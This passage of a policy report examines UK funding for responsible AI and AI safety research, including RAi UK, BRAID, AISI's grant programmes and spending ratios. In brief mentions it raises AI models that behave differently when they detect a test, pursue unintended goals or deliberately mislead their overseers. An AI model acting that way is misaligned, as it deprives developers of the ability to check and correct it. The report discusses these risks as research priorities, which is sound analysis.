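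Its effect on policy is harder to judge. The researchers made 26 recommendations, including public registers of police AI and independent national testing. The government has promised a register, but in a white paper published before the team's final report. Statewatch says that forces may be able to leave out sensitive tools and that completing the register appears to be voluntary. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that the Home Office is spending £75 million over three years on PoliceAI, a national centre that will help all 43 forces adopt AI. That is about 22 times the grant for PROBabLE Futures.

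### BRAID and the UK-US partnership

AHRC's BRAID programme brings the arts and humanities into responsible AI research. In February 2024, on the day EPSRC announced the hubs, AHRC announced £2 million for ten six-month studies to work out what responsible AI means in particular settings. One looked at how museums might use AI to explain colonial collections without repeating the biases in them. Another involved creative workers in finding ways to assess how generative AI affects their rights and working conditions.

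AHRC also committed £7.6 million to a second phase, which extends BRAID into 2027 and 2028. UKRI said it would fund large demonstration projects, professional training and further rounds of BRAID fellowships. A fellow who works inside a government department or Ofcom can give officials research while they are still writing a policy. Research from a six-month university study seldom reaches officials at that stage.

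BRAID and RAi UK fund many of the same people. At least three of the ten BRAID study leaders also lead RAi UK projects. Oswald led a BRAID study of the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police before starting PROBabLE Futures. Judy Robertson of the University of Edinburgh led a BRAID study of generative AI in schools and then an RAi UK skills project for teachers. The overlap gives promising work a route to further funding, but it also means the two programmes support a narrower group of researchers than their separate budgets suggest.

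EPSRC put another £9 million from the International Science Partnerships Fund into research partnerships with the United States on trustworthy AI and AI for science. UKRI did not say how much each area would receive, so only an unknown share of the £9 million counts as responsible AI funding.

### Results so far

RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 157 publications and 36 influences on policy. The figures come from Researchfish, where researchers record the results of their own grants. By August 2025 they had recorded £1.9 million in further funding. RAi UK estimates the true figure at £3 million or more, which is less than a tenth of what UKRI put in.

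Changes in practice matter more, and the evidence for them is uneven. The Open University has adopted an AI teaching system that an RAi UK project developed and tested with learners. Another project contributed to an international engineering standard, published in 2024, for AI that interprets people's emotions. RAi UK's first projects began only in December 2023, so the project probably helped finish a standard that was already well advanced.

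Other results show that the work reached people, but not that they used it. Robertson's team sent every secondary school in Scotland a handbook on teaching AI, and free courses on AI and law have had 56,000 views. Five police forces were reviewing guidance on accountable AI.

RAi UK says that three NHS trusts piloted AdSoLve's toolkit, and that identified demographic bias in diagnostic AI fell by 15% while clinicians' confidence in the AI's output rose by 20%. It does not explain how either change was measured. Higher confidence is not necessarily good, since PROBabLE Futures found that people may stop checking tools they trust.

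### Does this work help with advanced AI?

Nearly all of these projects concern AI that organisations already use or could soon buy. Anyone worried mainly about much more powerful systems could object that the funding does not address the hardest problems. Checklists for police forces and participatory audits, for example, will not reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test or stop it from pursuing goals its developers never intended.

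When RAi UK invited keystone bids in November 2023, it wrote that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term AI safety, but that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". With today's AI, a false witness statement can already send someone to prison, and a programme devoted only to future systems would not address that risk.

That is a good reason to fund both kinds of research, but neither can replace the other. RAi UK has done little direct work on advanced AI. Its chief executive, Gopal Ramchurn, advised on the International AI Safety Report, mainly on sustainability, and one collaboration grant supports work on national AI governance with Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The research on human oversight may be more relevant. If people check AI tools less as the tools improve, oversight will get worse with more capable systems, including any that deliberately mislead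 them.

### After the present grants

UKRI's 2026 framework sets goals for responsible AI up to 2031. By then, UKRI wants regulated industries to be using AI systems that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable, and Britain to be among the leaders in setting global standards. UKRI promises to fund technical research on safety, explainability and bias alongside research on how organisations use AI.

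UKRI also says it will help all the AI projects it funds to work responsibly, with tools and training "mandated where appropriate". A firm requirement could have more effect than another specialist programme, because it would reach the researchers who build AI as well as those who study its consequences. But UKRI has not defined "appropriate", so the promise could also have very little effect.

The framework does not mention RAi UK or BRAID, or commit money to a successor to either. It proposes to bring researchers, regulators and users of AI together in "single funding programmes", which may mean responsible AI becomes part of larger projects instead of having its own consortium. The keystone grants must end by March 2028, two years before UKRI's current budget ends.

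## AI safety grants and their share of the money

AISI's main grant programmes for outside researchers have been the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Alignment Project.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the then technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gives the example of curbing fake images through the platforms that spread them instead of the models that generate them. The AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, classes research on the models themselves, such as tests for harmful capabilities, as "model safety".

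Applications opened in October 2024. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 grants of up to £200,000. The rest of the £8.5 million would follow in later phases. Project leaders had to work in Britain but could pass up to 30% of a grant to partners abroad.

AISI received more than 300 applications. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment, and over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. AISI had reserved the right to decide part of this stage by lottery. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, of the cyber security company NCC Group, then assessed the 82. AISI chose the final 20, a choice that a research council would have made in an ordinary UKRI competition.

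The projects listed in the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* are to last 12 months. One would develop ways to investigate AI accidents, and others would study AI agents in telecoms networks and the use of AI in judges' decisions.

AISI apparently never awarded any second-phase grants, although it had told applicants that a main purpose of the first phase was to find promising directions for larger grants. The AI Security Institute's *Grants*, published after it had chosen the 20 projects, describes the programme as closed and does not mention another phase. A later update to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024), a blog post by an AI auditing company, states that DSIT confirmed a second phase of £4–4.5 million in July 2025, but no official announcement appears to support this. The £8.5 million is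 therefore a ceiling, and AISI seems to have committed less than half of it.

### Judging websites and locating photographs

One of the 20 grants went to Michael Bronstein of Oxford and two colleagues to develop AI that helps people judge whether online information is reliable. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected text from about 50 million websites a month, and the billion or so links between them, around the time of the 2024 US election. They then trained models to classify sites as credible or not.

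A model that used only a site's text was right about 73% of the time, and one that used only links about 69%. Combining the two raised accuracy to 84%, and adding data from earlier months raised it to 85%. The best existing method tested was 56% accurate.

The 85% score is weak evidence of how well the method detects misinformation, because nearly all the labelled sites came from datasets on phishing, in which fake sites trick people into giving up passwords. Fewer than 5,000 came from datasets on misinformation. A model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47% on the full test, no better than guessing. The team also ran a test closer to the grant's purpose, using experts' credibility ratings for about 11,500 news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error fell by a third, from 0.162 to 0.107.

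Another grant funds research on AI that can identify a photo's location. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on photos with the location data removed. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within a kilometre of the right spot. About 85% of those photos contained text, which probably helped. The same model placed only 12% of street-level scenes from around the world within 100 kilometres.

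That is accurate enough to help a stalker, and newer models are probably better. Developers can limit this use. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location in 61% of cases, mostly because it refused, while GPT-4.1 almost always answered.

A team at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, used its grant to study false information during crises (Stockwell, 2025, *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*). The team linked AI to false information in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). In one case, the chatbot Grok said a genuine police video of a protest was fake, and the claim drew two million views (The Independent, *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*). The researchers want the government to prepare a response plan for such cases, and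 they want chatbots to warn users during an incident that their answers are unreliable.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of funders. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. These figures come from AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms the total.

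| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Usual maximum grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Total | About £4m (first phase) | £27m |
| Project leaders | Based in Britain | Based in eight countries |

Both February announcements described the £27 million as "available", which does not necessarily mean it had been awarded. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later stated that over £27 million "were awarded" in the first round. If so, the average grant was about £450,000.

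The British government's share is not public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, which leaves at most £21.4 million from the other funders. These include AISI, UKRI and ARIA, as well as Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Some of the grants are not British money. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian programme is funding two of its researchers' projects.

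AISI also tests models made by some of these companies, so their contributions create a possible conflict of interest. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assess full proposals, which should reduce that risk. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read.

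The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August, AISI had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Research that fits more than one label

Programme names don't reliably show who does safety research, because some hub directors also hold systemic safety grants. Bronstein directs the Erlangen hub and holds a systemic safety grant. Themis Prodromakis, who directs the APRIL electronics hub, shares one for a project on AI and investment strategies.

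A single paper can belong to several programmes. Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge both the AISI grant and money from an EPSRC AI hub. The geolocation study credits AISI and RAi UK, so it counts as both systemic safety and responsible AI. But it consists of tests on models, which AISI's guide treats as model safety.

Some alignment research could also advance capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to make the results of AI training more predictable. Their work includes testing whether a change to a model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, developers could use the change to build more capable models, whether or not they care about alignment.

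The calculations below therefore sort money by each programme's main purpose, then check how much the answer changes under other definitions.

### The February 2024 package

On the day it announced the hubs, UKRI committed £98.6 million to AI: £80 million (81%) for the hubs, £9.6 million (10%) for BRAID and £9 million (9%) for research partnerships with the United States. Only part of the £9 million is for trustworthy AI.

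Three hubs (INFORMED-AI, generative models and edge AI) include trustworthiness, responsibility or security in their stated aims, and their estimated awards total £26.4 million. Universities make similar promises for ProbAI, CHAI and Erlangen, whose estimated awards total about £24.4 million.

| What counts as safety or responsible AI | Amount | Share of package |
|---|---|---|
| US partnerships only, with responsible AI excluded where possible | Up to £9.0m | Up to 9% |
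| BRAID only | £9.6m | 10% |
| BRAID and all the US partnerships | £18.6m | 19% |
| BRAID and the three hubs | £36.0m | 37% |
| BRAID, the US partnerships and the three hubs | £45.0m | 46% |
| The same, plus ProbAI, CHAI and Erlangen | £69.4m | 70% |

The most sensible estimate of AI safety's share of the money is 10% to 19%. Counting a whole hub as safety research because its summary includes the word "trustworthy" would overstate the share, since most of its staff may be working on something else. But a strict count would exclude some useful work, such as protecting edge AI from cyber attack, which is security research under any definition even if it does nothing to control a highly capable model.

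The result also depends on which packages are counted. Adding the £54 million package of June 2023, which included RAi UK, raises the share for responsible AI to 28% (£42.6 million of £152.6 million), with no hubs or US partnerships counted as responsible AI. Both packages are much smaller than UKRI's whole AI portfolio, which its then chief executive, Ottoline Leyser, put at £1 billion in February 2024.

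### The hubs and the safety grants

The £80 million for the hubs is 9.4 times the £8.5 million ceiling for the systemic safety grants and 20 times their £4 million first phase. The second ratio better reflects the grants awarded, because AISI seems not to have awarded the remaining £4.5 million.

But the hubs' money is spread over five years, an average of £16 million a year, which is four times what the systemic grants provided in their only year. Counting the three hubs named above as safety research would reduce the original ratio from 20 to 1.8, with £53.6 million for the remaining hubs and £30.4 million for safety research.

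Including the Alignment Project also makes a large difference. Its £27 million and the systemic grants' £4 million add up to £31 million, so the hubs received 2.6 times as much. The £31 million overstates the government's own spending on AI safety, because companies, charities and other countries paid for some of the alignment grants.

### The budgets for 2026 to 2030

UKRI's two AI budget lines total £1,585 million, which is 6.6 times the £240 million that DSIT planned for AISI. If AISI receives all of the Treasury's extra £120 million in the same four years, the ratio would fall to 4.4.

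| Assumption | UKRI's AI lines compared with safety funding |
|---|---|
| AISI's original plan | 6.6 times |
| With the promised £120m | 4.4 times |
| With the £120m, and a tenth of UKRI's AI lines moved to the safety side | 2.8 times |
| Known AISI grants only, without its in-house work | About 60 times |

The third row is based on the assumption that UKRI will spend the same proportion on responsible AI as BRAID received in the February 2024 package. UKRI has not published a figure for this spending. The second row is for readers who do not count responsible AI as safety.

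The last row compares UKRI's four-year budget with the roughly £25 million of grants AISI has already announced, of which £4 million is for systemic safety and at most £21.4 million is for alignment. AISI will probably award more by 2030, and it also runs a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, so the real ratio should be much lower. The row excludes AISI's in-house work, which makes sense for estimating how much money universities can apply for, but not for estimating how much the government spends on safety, since testing dangerous capabilities is a central part of AISI's job.

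These ratios also leave out some spending on both AI research and AI safety. UKRI will fund more AI research through ordinary grants, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in Safeguarded AI, a state-funded safety programme outside both budgets.

### How much should go to safety?

The best-known target is for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for it in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that AI was advancing much faster than the means to control it, and cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

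AISI's original budget is 13% of the combined total for AISI and UKRI's AI lines, and the extra £120 million would raise that to 19%. For safety and responsible AI to reach a third, UKRI would have to spend about £290 million, or 18% of its AI lines, on them. This is possible, because "ethical use" covers much of what RAi UK and BRAID do. If only research on serious harm from advanced AI counts, Britain is probably well short of a third.

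One weakness of a fixed share is that it treats all other AI research as equally risky. A hub that predicts how patients will respond to treatment adds little to the danger that worries Bengio and Hinton. The case for matching safety money is stronger for the new Oxford and UCL laboratories, which are looking for new ways to build and train AI.

Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers needs its own funding, because a chemistry or healthcare team would not normally do it. Making safety part of every project has a different benefit: researchers who build a system can fix faults that outsiders might never see. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said in February 2026 that safety should be "baked into" AI "from the outset", and UKRI's framework promises tools and training for all its AI projects. But EPSRC already assessed responsible innovation when it chose the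 hubs, and the published budgets do not show how much safety research followed.

Ministers have mostly presented safety as a way to get people to use AI. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, launched the systemic grants, he said his focus was "speeding up the adoption of AI", and he wanted more public trust to achieve that. Kanishka Narayan, then AI minister, made the same argument for alignment research. The argument has helped to win money for safety from a government that wants growth, but it is a poor guide to how much money safety needs, because people can trust an unsafe system and the most serious risks may come from models that the public has never used.

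In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that the government had come to focus too narrowly on high-stakes AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to the opportunities of AI and to near-term risks, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The systemic grants, announced three months later, fit that advice better than the much larger Alignment Project does.
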